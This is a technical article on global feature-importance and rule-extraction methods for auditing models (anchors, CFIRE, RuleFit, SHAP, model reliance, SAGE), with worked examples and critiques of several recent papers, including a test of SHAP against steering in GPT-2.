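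The threshold also has to suit the base rate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models for tabular data on balanced datasets, where 95% precision is a demanding level. In the running example, with the review sample as the perturbation distribution, the best anchor for any unflagged input would be the empty rule, because its 99% precision passes the threshold and it covers every input. With $\tau$ at 0.995, the empty rule fails and the best anchor becomes "if C does not fire, do not flag", which is the correct explanation and has 99% coverage and 100% precision. Flagged inputs don't have this problem, since only a rule that mentions C can be precise enough for them.

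### From local explanations to global rules

An anchor explains one prediction, and a reviewer needs rules for the whole model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, build them from the attribution matrix. Their method handles each class separately, using the inputs that the network assigns to it:

1. Compute local attributions for each input and divide them by the input's total. Features with a share above 1% count as important.
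2. Find sets of features that are important together on at least 1% of the class's inputs. If adding a feature to a set would not lose any of its inputs, keep only the larger set.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box around the inputs in question, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, use a small decision tree to cut it into smaller boxes.
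4. Choose boxes one after another, each time taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered, until they cover the class.

Each box is a rule. The 1% in the second step refers to the class rather than the whole sample. C is important on all ten flagged inputs, so it would easily pass that step.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They compared it with two global versions of anchors, one limited to as many rules as CFIRE used and one with no limit. They list coverage among the established measures but publish no figures for it, and use F1 to measure errors and coverage together. If they calculated F1 over all classes together, and uncovered inputs lowered recall but not precision, then coverage would equal F1 divided by (2 × precision − F1). The last column gives this rough estimate for three of the datasets.

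| Dataset | Method | Precision | F1 | Rules | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | CFIRE | 0.89 | 0.86 | 14.0 | 93% |
| HELOC | Anchors, limited | 0.80 | 0.56 | 14.0 | 54% |
| HELOC | Anchors, unlimited | 0.89 | 0.89 | 68.5 | 100% |
| Wine | CFIRE | 0.85 | 0.66 | 4.3 | 63% |
| Wine | Anchors, limited | 0.88 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 40% |
| Wine | Anchors, unlimited | 0.95 | 0.87 | 10.4 | 84% |
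| Diggle | CFIRE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 9.6 | 75% |
| Diggle | Anchors, limited | 0.71 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 75% |
| Diggle | Anchors, unlimited | 0.74 | 0.71 | 16.8 | 92% |

On Diggle, CFIRE's rules are almost always right where they apply, but they seem to leave about a quarter of the inputs without a rule. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that coverage could be better when there are more than two classes. The boxes are probably part of the reason. They extend only as far as the most extreme inputs used to build them, so a new input just outside every box gets no rule. For Wine, only 36 inputs were used.

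An average can also hide a class with no rules. Müller and colleagues therefore count a method as failing on a network if any class has no rule or if overall precision is no better than chance. CFIRE failed on 13 of the 700 networks, the limited version of anchors on 564, and the unlimited version on 65.

The study also includes a real example of different rules that describe one network about equally well. For a network that predicts whether people will donate blood, CFIRE produced one rule set from LIME attributions and another from Integrated Gradients, with F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895. The first set predicts a donation if the person donated recently and has given a fairly large total amount, while the second requires only a very large total. The second set does use how recently the person donated, but in its rule for non-donors. The scores don't show which set is closer to what the network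 computes.

The rules for different classes can also overlap. In the LIME set, a person with a recent donation and a moderate total satisfies both the rule for donors and the rule for non-donors. CFIRE then uses whichever rule was more accurate on the inputs it learned from.

### Rules for graph networks

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) report coverage in more detail in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*. They study a simple type of network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. The network's scores for a paper are a linear function of the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away.

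The linearity makes exact local explanations possible. For each node, the method starts with every word in reach and tries dropping them one at a time. It leaves a word out if the predicted class would stay the same no matter which of the dropped words were deleted. The remaining words are a minimal set that guarantees the prediction.

The method then describes each node with statements of the form "word $j$ is in this node's explanation, at a distance of $k$ links", and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from them. Each path through the tree is a rule. Cavalcante and Rocha define a rule's coverage as the fraction of test nodes on which it fires, although they count all nodes in their coverage table. They compare the new method with LogicXGNN, an earlier method that also uses decision trees. Each cell gives the new method's result first.

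| Dataset | Fidelity | Number of rules | Coverage of the largest rule | Coverage of the ten largest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% vs 100% | 6 vs 4 | 40.0% vs 42.9% | 100% vs 100% |
| Cora | 90.7% vs 78.6% | 77 vs 318 | 13.8% vs 8.6% | 79.8% vs 34.6% |
| Citeseer | 83.5% vs 76.6% | 72 vs 445 | 22.2% vs 3.8% | 85.5% vs 20.4% |
| PubMed | 99.9% vs 69.7% | 31 vs 153 | 34.4% vs 10.4% | 98.8% vs 53.4% |

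The paths of a decision tree never overlap and together cover every node, so the coverages of the new method's 77 rules for Cora add up to 100% however good or bad the rules are. The average rule covers 1.3%. The top-ten figure measures how concentrated the coverage is, with ten rules covering four-fifths of Cora. It doesn't measure how often those ten rules are right, and neither does the fidelity of 90.7%, which is for the complete set.

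The higher fidelity also needs care, because the method computes each explanation for the class the network has already predicted. The statements that go into the tree therefore carry information about the answer the tree has to reproduce. Cavalcante and Rocha ran LogicXGNN on the network's processed features, which lack this information. Because the explanations depend on the prediction, nobody can apply the rules to a new node without first running the network and computing the explanation. Each local explanation comes with a guarantee, but Cavalcante and Rocha note that the global rules do not.

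### Rule importance in RuleFit

For built-in rules, coverage can be combined with the size of the effect. According to *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), a tutorial on models of this kind, Friedman and Popescu define a rule's importance as the absolute value of its coefficient times its standard deviation. A rule with coverage $s$ is 1 on a fraction $s$ of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ and

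$$\text{importance} = |a|\,\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

The square root is 0.5 for a rule that covers half of the inputs and 0.0995 for a rule that covers 1%. With the same coefficient, the 1% rule is about a fifth as important. The difference is larger with mean absolute attribution, which would make the 1% rule's score 50 times smaller with a baseline of zero and about 25 times smaller with a baseline at the average.

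The difference reverses the ranking in the running example. A counts as a rule that adds 1 on half of the inputs, with a constant of −0.5.

| Component | Mean absolute attribution, baseline zero | Mean absolute attribution, baseline at the average | RuleFit importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.995 |

C now ranks first, but only just ahead of B, which never changes whether an input is flagged. RuleFit importance measures how much a rule spreads out the scores, regardless of the flagging threshold. If C fired on one input instead of ten, its importance would fall to 0.32 and it would rank last again.

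The formula gives the same importance to a rule that covers 1% of inputs and to one that covers 99%. This is sensible because "if C fires, add 10" and "if C does not fire, subtract 10" produce the same predictions once the constant is adjusted. If C fires on 1% of inputs, coverage alone would make the second rule look 99 times as important as the first.

Coverage also affects the coefficients. RuleFit chooses them by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_k |a_k|$, which sets many of them to zero. To spread the scores as much as a 50% rule does, a 1% rule needs a coefficient five times as large, which makes its penalty five times as large too. Friedman and Popescu could have removed this effect by dividing each rule by its standard deviation before fitting, but they kept it because a rule with very low or very high coverage depends on few training examples and makes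 the model less stable. As a result, a rare rule with a real effect, such as one for a planted trigger, may get a coefficient that is too small or drop out of the model before anyone calculates its importance.

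## Does a score near zero mean that a component can be ignored?

People often use global scores to decide what to leave out. In their survey, Bhattacharjee and colleagues list scientific studies that rank features by mean absolute SHAP value and then concentrate on the top of the list. One study of wastewater treatment, for example, looked more closely at only 4 of its 32 features. According to the survey, scientists are careful about discarding features outright, but studying only the top of a ranking still ignores the rest. That can be a mistake if a low-scoring component acts rarely, if another component can substitute for it, or if the score depends on inputs that never occur.

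### Rare components

In the running example, C has the lowest mean absolute attribution, 0.1, but causes every flag. One of the listed studies counts a feature as significant only if its score is at least twice the average. The average here is 0.3, so A, B and C would all fail this test.

A low score does limit how often a component can have a large effect. If a component has an attribution of size $t$ or more on $k$ of $n$ inputs, its score $I$ is at least $kt/n$, so

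$$k \le \frac{nI}{t}$$

C can therefore have an attribution of 10 on at most 1,000 × 0.1 / 10 = 10 inputs, which is exactly how many there are. To rule out even one attribution of that size, the score would have to be below 0.01 in a sample of 1,000 and below 0.00001 in a sample of a million, so no single cut-off for "near zero" works for both sample sizes. Looking up the component's largest attribution is easier.

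Explaining the flag instead of the score helps only partly. If the output is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, A and B get exactly 0 and C moves to first place, but C's mean absolute attribution is 0.01, which still looks negligible.

Average loss can also hide C's importance. Suppose all ten flags are correct. Without C the system would miss all ten, but its accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99%. A reviewer who ablates a rare component should therefore measure the effect on the inputs where it acts, or separately for each class. Either method requires a sample that contains such inputs.

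### Redundant components

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, ablating either input alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. In the Shapley calculation, the input added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5 on average over the two orders.

Ablating one component at a time tests whether the model needs that component while all the others stay in place. If the model needs one of two components but can use either, ablating each alone will have no effect. A reviewer who deletes every component that showed no effect will then remove both, and the output will collapse. It is safer to delete one component and then test the rest again.

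*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) compares four definitions of importance. Each starts from a value for every set of components. Here, that value is the output when only that set is present.

Other measures besides the Shapley value and ablation from the full set include *bivariate association* and *marginal contribution importance* (MCI). Bivariate association is the value of a component alone, and MCI is the largest contribution that a component makes to any set.

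The table shows the results of applying them to four small models. All inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Each entry is the score of a single input, which is the same whichever input is chosen.

| Definition | Maximum of two | Product of two | Mean of two | 1 if at least two of three are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate association | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
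| MCI | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same for the maximum, the product and the mean, so it doesn't predict the effect of ablating one input. In the last model, an input has no effect when it is the only one present or the only one missing, but removing any two changes the output from 1 to 0.

Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies of an input grows. If a model outputs the maximum of $m$ identical inputs, each input gets a value of $1/m$. With a hundred copies, each scores 0.01, although together they determine the output.

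MCI stays at 1 no matter how many copies there are. Harel and colleagues explain that MCI gives each feature its maximum contribution to avoid missing meaningful information, whereas SHAP splits the contribution between correlated features. If adding a component never lowers the value, an MCI of zero means that the component adds nothing to any set. MCI is therefore the safest of the four measures for deciding what to ignore, but calculating it exactly requires the value of every set.

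MCI can also give different global scores depending on whether you average over inputs before or after computing it. Suppose a feature is worth 0 alone on one input but adds 1 to the other feature, while on a second input it is worth 1 alone and adds nothing to the other feature. Its MCI is 1 on both inputs, so the average is 1. If you average the values first, the feature is worth 0.5 both alone and when added to the other feature, so its MCI is 0.5. Harel and colleagues prove that the properties that define MCI conflict with the requirement that global values and scores be averages of local ones.

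They also describe two penalised regression models trained on two identical features. One model (lasso) gives all the weight to one copy and the other (ridge) splits it equally, but their predictions are identical. In the lasso model, a score of zero for the unused copy is correct, because changing that copy would not change the output. But the score doesn't show that the information in the copy is unimportant, since a model that ignores height in inches may still depend on height in centimetres.

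A threshold can create redundancy even when contributions simply add up. Suppose the running example had a fourth component, D, that adds 10 on the same ten inputs as C. Ablating C alone would leave those scores at 9.5 or 10.5, above the threshold of 5. Ablating any one component would remove no flags, but ablating C and D together would remove all ten.

### Backups in language models

Redundancy of this kind is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another attention layer increases its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this self-repair across many later layers in different models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

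*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, where the model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, help write the correct name. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss, as their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

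A backup head can look exactly like a useless one while the model is intact. Gong and colleagues prove that two units can have the same activations, gradients and zero effect under single ablation, even though only one of them takes over when another component fails. No score computed from these quantities can distinguish the two. This limit does not apply to the units' Shapley values, which also take into account cases where other components are absent.

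Testing every combination is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the known heads in place and then with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the maximum of two inputs, ablating $x_1$ would have an effect of 0 with $x_2$ in place and 1 with $x_2$ removed.

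With this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking by single ablation. But the method depends on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance. In 12 further tests, they compared the ranking with a separate measure of repair, and the rank agreement was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

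Running the test in the opposite direction can find connections that the usual test misses. Researchers looking for the parts of a network that perform a task usually start from a normal run and replace activations with those from an altered text. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this finds at most some of the connections in an "OR gate", where any one of several components is enough. Starting from the altered text and restoring the normal activations finds all of them, but misses connections in "AND gates", where every component is necessary.

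These two tests correspond to ablation and bivariate association in the table of small models. Using both is enough to detect an effect in the maximum and product models. In the model that needs two of three inputs, neither test detects an effect if it changes one input at a time.

### A score of zero on every input

A component can have a small score, or seem harmless to ablate on its own, because it is rarely active or redundant with other components. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature's SHAP value can be exactly zero on every input in the data even though the output visibly depends on that feature.

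In their main example, the data have two features and lie on a ring. Some points have the same second feature but different first features, and the function gives them different outputs, so the first feature can't be discarded under the definition in the first section. Its SHAP value is nevertheless zero everywhere on the ring.

They found this function with a linear program. They divided the plane into a grid and treated the function's value in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are linear in these unknowns, so requiring a SHAP value of zero in every cell that contains data gives a set of linear equations. They then looked for a solution with the largest possible difference in value between two cells that differ only in the first feature.

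A made-up example illustrates the mechanism. It has four equally common data points, at the corners of a diamond, and the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$. The table gives the function's value at each combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the data points in bold.

| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| $x_2 = -1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |

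The output equals $x_1$ on all four data points. We can compute the SHAP value of $x_1$ at the point (1, 0) using the interventional version, which draws absent features from all four data points.

1. If $x_1$ arrives first, $x_2$ is still absent. It takes the value 0 half of the time, and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each. The average output is ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × (−3) = −1. With both features absent the average was 0, so $x_1$ contributes −1.
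2. If $x_1$ arrives second, $x_2$ is already fixed at 0. The average output before $x_1$ arrives is 0 and the output afterwards is 1, so $x_1$ contributes +1.
3. The average of the two contributions is 0.

The same cancellation happens at (−1, 0), and both contributions are zero at the other two points. The mean absolute attribution is therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives all of the attribution even though the output equals $x_1$ at every data point.

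The cancellation depends on the values of 3 and −3 at combinations that never occur in the data. Interventional SHAP evaluates the model at these combinations, although training doesn't constrain its outputs there. Conditional SHAP would give $x_1$ full credit in this example, but in other cases it may credit features the model doesn't use.

A trained model is unlikely to produce an exact zero by accident, so the ring mainly shows that a zero score does not guarantee that a feature is unimportant. Partial cancellation, which makes an important feature look minor, seems much more plausible, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not measure how often it happens. Earlier work has shown that people can exploit this gap between score and importance to hide what a model depends on.

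### The extended support

The solution is to also check the SHAP values at the missing combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the *extended distribution* by drawing each feature independently from its own values in the data. The *extended support* is the set of all combinations this can produce. For the ring it is the surrounding square, and for the diamond it is all nine cells of the table. At the four corner cells, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 2 or −2, which reveals its influence.

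Their first theorem shows that a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature anywhere in the extended support. Because the extended support contains the data, a reviewer can safely discard a feature that meets this condition. If the data already contain every combination of feature values, ordinary SHAP values are enough.

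The proof splits the SHAP value of feature $i$ into two parts:

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

$A_i f$ is a weighted average of the model's expected outputs when $i$ is present, and $B_i f$ is the same average when $i$ is absent, so $B_i f$ cannot depend on $i$. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and cannot depend on $i$ either. The hard step is to show that $A_i$ is reversible, so applying it cannot remove a dependence on $i$. Therefore $f$ itself does not depend on $i$.

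### Small scores and KernelSHAP

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It assumes that the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that both the baseline data and the explained inputs come from the extended distribution. If the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$, there is a function $g$ that does not use the feature and satisfies

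$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where the average is over the extended distribution. The factor $d^2$ appears because the SHAP calculation can shrink a feature's effect by a factor of up to $d$, and the theorem squares the difference.

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a constant equal to the average output already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, which requires a score below 0.0025 with 10 features and below 0.000025 with 100.

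The average can also be small when errors on real inputs are large. If real inputs make up only 1% of the extended distribution, $g$ could differ from the model by 1 on all of them, and this would add only 0.01 to the average. The theorem for exact zeros doesn't have this problem, because it covers every point.

The second theorem does not protect rare components either. In the running example, let the output be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Under the extended distribution, C's SHAP value is 0.99 when C fires and −0.01 otherwise, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.0198. The theorem guarantees that some function without C has a mean squared error below 9 × 0.0198, or about 0.18. A function that never flags anything meets this bound, with an error of 0.01, so C can count as "safe to discard" even if discarding it loses every flag.

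A third theorem covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values. KernelSHAP samples sets of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. No known results showed how closely it approximates true SHAP values, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP's own output. If the mean absolute value of that output is at most $\varepsilon$ on suitably shuffled data, the limit becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the result on this sample and the result KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data.

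The paper cites earlier work that found this gap to be small. But the theorem also multiplies the gap by $d^2$, so with 30 features a gap of 0.0003 raises the limit above 0.25.

### Permuting the columns

The remedy takes only a few extra lines of code:

1. Put the data in a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle the values within each column at random, independently of the other columns.
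3. Run SHAP or KernelSHAP on the shuffled matrix, using its rows both as the baseline data and as the inputs to explain.
4. Average the absolute values for each feature.

Shuffling keeps each feature's values but removes the links between features, so the shuffled rows behave like draws from the extended distribution. With a large sample from the diamond, the score of $x_1$ would rise from 0 to about 0.5, and the score of $x_2$ would stay at about 0.5.

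The drawback is that the new score includes the model's behaviour on combinations of values that may never occur. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, shuffling creates people who are 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall. A model may react strongly to such a mismatch, but a large score caused by that reaction may not matter when the model is used on real data. Shuffling can also make both height columns look necessary when either would be enough, because neither column determines the other any more.

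Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the procedure to people who already rely on averaged SHAP values. They do not recommend it as a first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist. If a feature scores near zero on the original data but much higher after shuffling, the next step is to find out which combinations of feature values produce the difference and whether they could occur in the model's inputs.

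## Does a high score mean that the model relies on a component?

In the running example, component A has the highest mean absolute attribution, but removing it would change every score without adding or removing a flag. The system therefore relies on A for its scores but not for its flags.

If a component never changes the output, its interventional Shapley value is zero. An exact score above zero therefore proves that the function depends on the component, but perhaps only for combinations of values that never occur. In the diamond example from the previous section, $x_2$ gets all of the attribution, yet $x_1$ alone determines the output at every data point. A conditional Shapley value above zero doesn't prove even that the function depends on the component.

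A high score also doesn't guarantee that ablating the component alone will change the output, since a redundant component may compensate for its loss. And the score doesn't measure whether the component makes the model's answers better or worse.

### Permutation importance and model reliance

To find out whether a component improves the model's outputs, one needs the correct answers. Permutation importance uses them to measure how much the loss rises after shuffling one feature's values among the inputs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend this idea from random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to any prediction model. Their measure is *model reliance*:

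$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f(x'_j,\, x_{-j}),\, y\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f(x_j,\, x_{-j}),\, y\bigr)\bigr]}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct answer, $x_{-j}$ is all features other than $j$, and $x'_j$ is the value of feature $j$ from another, independently drawn input. A model reliance of 2 means the loss doubles when the feature becomes uninformative, and a reliance of 1 means the loss stays the same.

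Ordinary permutation importance shuffles the feature's values once at random. Fisher and colleagues instead average over every possible pair of different inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 such pairs, so they also offer a faster version that splits the sample in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

To apply the measure to the running example, suppose that the correct score is the sum of B's and C's contributions, and that A only adds noise. Suppose also that half of A's contributions are positive and half negative among the inputs on which B fires, among those on which C fires and among the rest. If the loss is squared error, A adds 0.5² = 0.25 to it on every input, so the original loss is 0.25.

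Swapping A's values between inputs replaces one noisy value with another, so the loss stays at 0.25 and A's model reliance is exactly 1. Swapping B's values affects the loss only when B fires on one input of the pair and not on the other, which happens in 18% of pairs. The extra loss is 0.18 × 3² = 1.62, so B's model reliance is (0.25 + 1.62) / 0.25, or about 7.5. The same calculation gives about 8.9 for C. A has the highest mean absolute attribution, but the model's accuracy does not rely on it.

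Model reliance can also be below 1. This happens, for example, when a model treats a feature as positively related to the answer but the true relation is negative, so the model's error is lower with random values than with the real ones. Fisher and colleagues point out that such models are usually suboptimal, because in many cases another model with a reliance of exactly 1 performs at least as well.

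The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero, as it would be in the running example if all ten flags were correct and the loss were the share of wrong decisions. The difference between the two losses can still be used. It is 0 for A and B and 0.0198 for C, where about half comes from missed flags and half from false ones.

Permutation can also work without labels. Fisher and colleagues mention work by Datta and others that measures how much the predictions change when features are permuted, regardless of the loss. In the running example, the average size of this change is 0.5 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.198 for C, the same as mean absolute attribution with a baseline at the average. Permutation importance therefore differs from mean absolute attribution here because it compares predictions with correct answers, not because it shuffles features.

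### SAGE

Permutation importance changes one feature at a time, so it can miss redundant features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley value to the loss instead. In their method, SAGE, the value of a set of features is the amount by which those features reduce the model's loss:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_\varnothing,\, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_S(X_S),\, Y)\bigr]$$

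$f_S$ is the model's average output given only the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output given no features. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value for $v_f$. The SAGE values of all features add up to the difference between the loss from always predicting the model's average output and the model's actual loss.

SAGE values are the averages over inputs of SHAP values computed for the loss instead of the output, with their signs kept. The signs matter because a positive value means that the feature reduced the loss on that input and a negative value means that it increased the loss. Covert and colleagues estimate the average directly, which in their tests took between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer model evaluations than explaining each input separately.

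In the running example, with A as noise, the loss without any components is 1.74. Adding B first lowers the loss by 0.75, and adding it after C lowers it by 0.81, so B's SAGE value is the average, 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.96 for C. Adding A at any point in the order raises the loss by 0.25, so its SAGE value is −0.25. If A's contributions were instead part of the correct score, adding A would always lower the loss by 0.25.

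| Measure | Uses labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | no | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model reliance, A is noise | yes | 1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| SAGE, A is noise | yes | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| SAGE, A belongs to the correct score | yes | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of the output's variance | no | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The last row comes from one of several alternatives described in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024). The paper groups Shapley-based measures by the quantity they divide among the features, such as a single prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the fit of a regression. The variance version uses no labels but gives the same values as SAGE when the model is exactly right.

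C rises to first place mainly because squaring makes one contribution of 10 count as much as 400 contributions of 0.5. The labels matter only for A, where they determine whether the value is +0.25 or −0.25. A different loss could produce another ranking, so a report of loss-based importance has to name the loss.

### How well SAGE works

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets. For each, they picked several thousand random sets of features, retrained the model on each set, and correlated its performance with the summed scores of the included features. SAGE was best or nearly best every time, with correlations from 0.99 for bank marketing data to 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Permutation importance did almost as well, also at 0.99 and 0.49. Scoring each feature by retraining without it did far worse on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because removing any one pixel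 hardly changes a network's performance.

The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so it does not show how much SAGE improves on them. Like other tests that retrain the model, it measures how useful the features are for the task rather than how much one trained model relies on them.

In a second experiment, which is closer to what a reviewer needs, Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in the bank marketing model's test data. In one version they added 1 to every month, and in others they gave the length of phone calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE value of the month dropped well below its level on clean data, which pointed to the source of the problem. Mean absolute attribution might not have revealed the shifted months, because the wrong months could affect the model's output about as much as the right ones.

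SAGE has the same baseline problem as SHAP. Its original definition is conditional, so two perfectly correlated features always get equal scores, even if the model uses only one of them. The software uses the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using SAGE or any other global Shapley score to select features without further argument, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

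### Reliance in other models

A loss-based score for one model does not show that a good model has to rely on the feature. One model might use height in centimetres and another height in inches, with identical predictions. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the range of model reliance over all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Bigr]$$

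$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$ is the set of these nearly equivalent models. If the top of the range is low, anyone building a model can drop the feature with little loss of performance. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class has to rely on it. For height in inches, the range would start at 1, which means no reliance, because a model can use height in centimetres instead.

They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants in the United States for the risk of reoffending. They had its scores but could not inspect the system itself, so they studied models that predict those scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check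 directly. The models were also judged on how well they predicted COMPAS scores rather than actual reoffending, so the analysis does not show whether the scores are accurate.

### A test of SHAP against steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores predict the effects of interventions on a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for layer 7, and SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The test had four steps:

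1. Train two probes, which are small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from the latents at its last token. One was linear. The other was a small neural network that used only 116 latents, chosen because they had non-zero weights in the linear probe and fired on at least 5% of the validation sentences.
2. Compute attributions for the probes' outputs with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. Average each latent's attributions over 2,000 new sentences.
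3. Steer the language model by adding a fixed amount to one latent's activation at the last token, and record how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.
4. Compare the attribution scores with the steering effects over the 116 latents, once for size and once for direction.

The probes classified 76% and 74% of the validation sentences correctly. The table gives the rank correlations with the steering effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For the linear probe, the three attribution methods are mathematically identical.

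| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Weight in the probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient times distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Latents with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak, and the scores had no reliable link with the direction of the effects. For the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the interventions. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores are right, since methods with similar formulas can share errors.

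Even the weak relationship is not robust. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered every token instead of only the last, the correlation for the nonlinear probe fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. They also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 latents, and no result remained significant after correction across all the draws.

### What the SHAP scores in that test measured

The global SHAP score in this study is the signed average, not mean absolute attribution. In a linear model with the average input as the baseline, signed attributions average to zero. Here the baseline came from 100 background sentences and the scores from 2,000 other sentences in the same dataset, so the averages were not exactly zero, but the remainder was mostly sampling error. The sign of a global score is therefore close to random, and one would expect no link with direction even if the probe were a perfect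 guide to the language model. The weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41. A similar problem probably affects the nonlinear probe's global scores.

Another problem is that the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions act on the language model. A latent may be a good sign of a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 produces next, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail to predict the steering effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the latents affect the language model's output. With this design, however, the weak correlations could reflect a failure of SHAP, of the probe, or of both.

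The study is also limited to one task, one layer and a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It gives good reason to distrust signed averages and rankings computed from probes, but it does not show how well mean absolute attribution would have done if computed for the language model's own output.

### Controlling for inactive latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared global scores with local ones. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 latents with the largest local SHAP values and the 20 with the largest global scores. They then ablated each latent and checked whether the local or global scores better predicted the effects on that sentence.

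The comparison is biased towards local attributions. Many latents with high global scores are inactive on any particular sentence, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Local attributions reflect which latents are active, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they rank the latents that matter. To remove this advantage, the researchers repeated the comparison with only the active latents.

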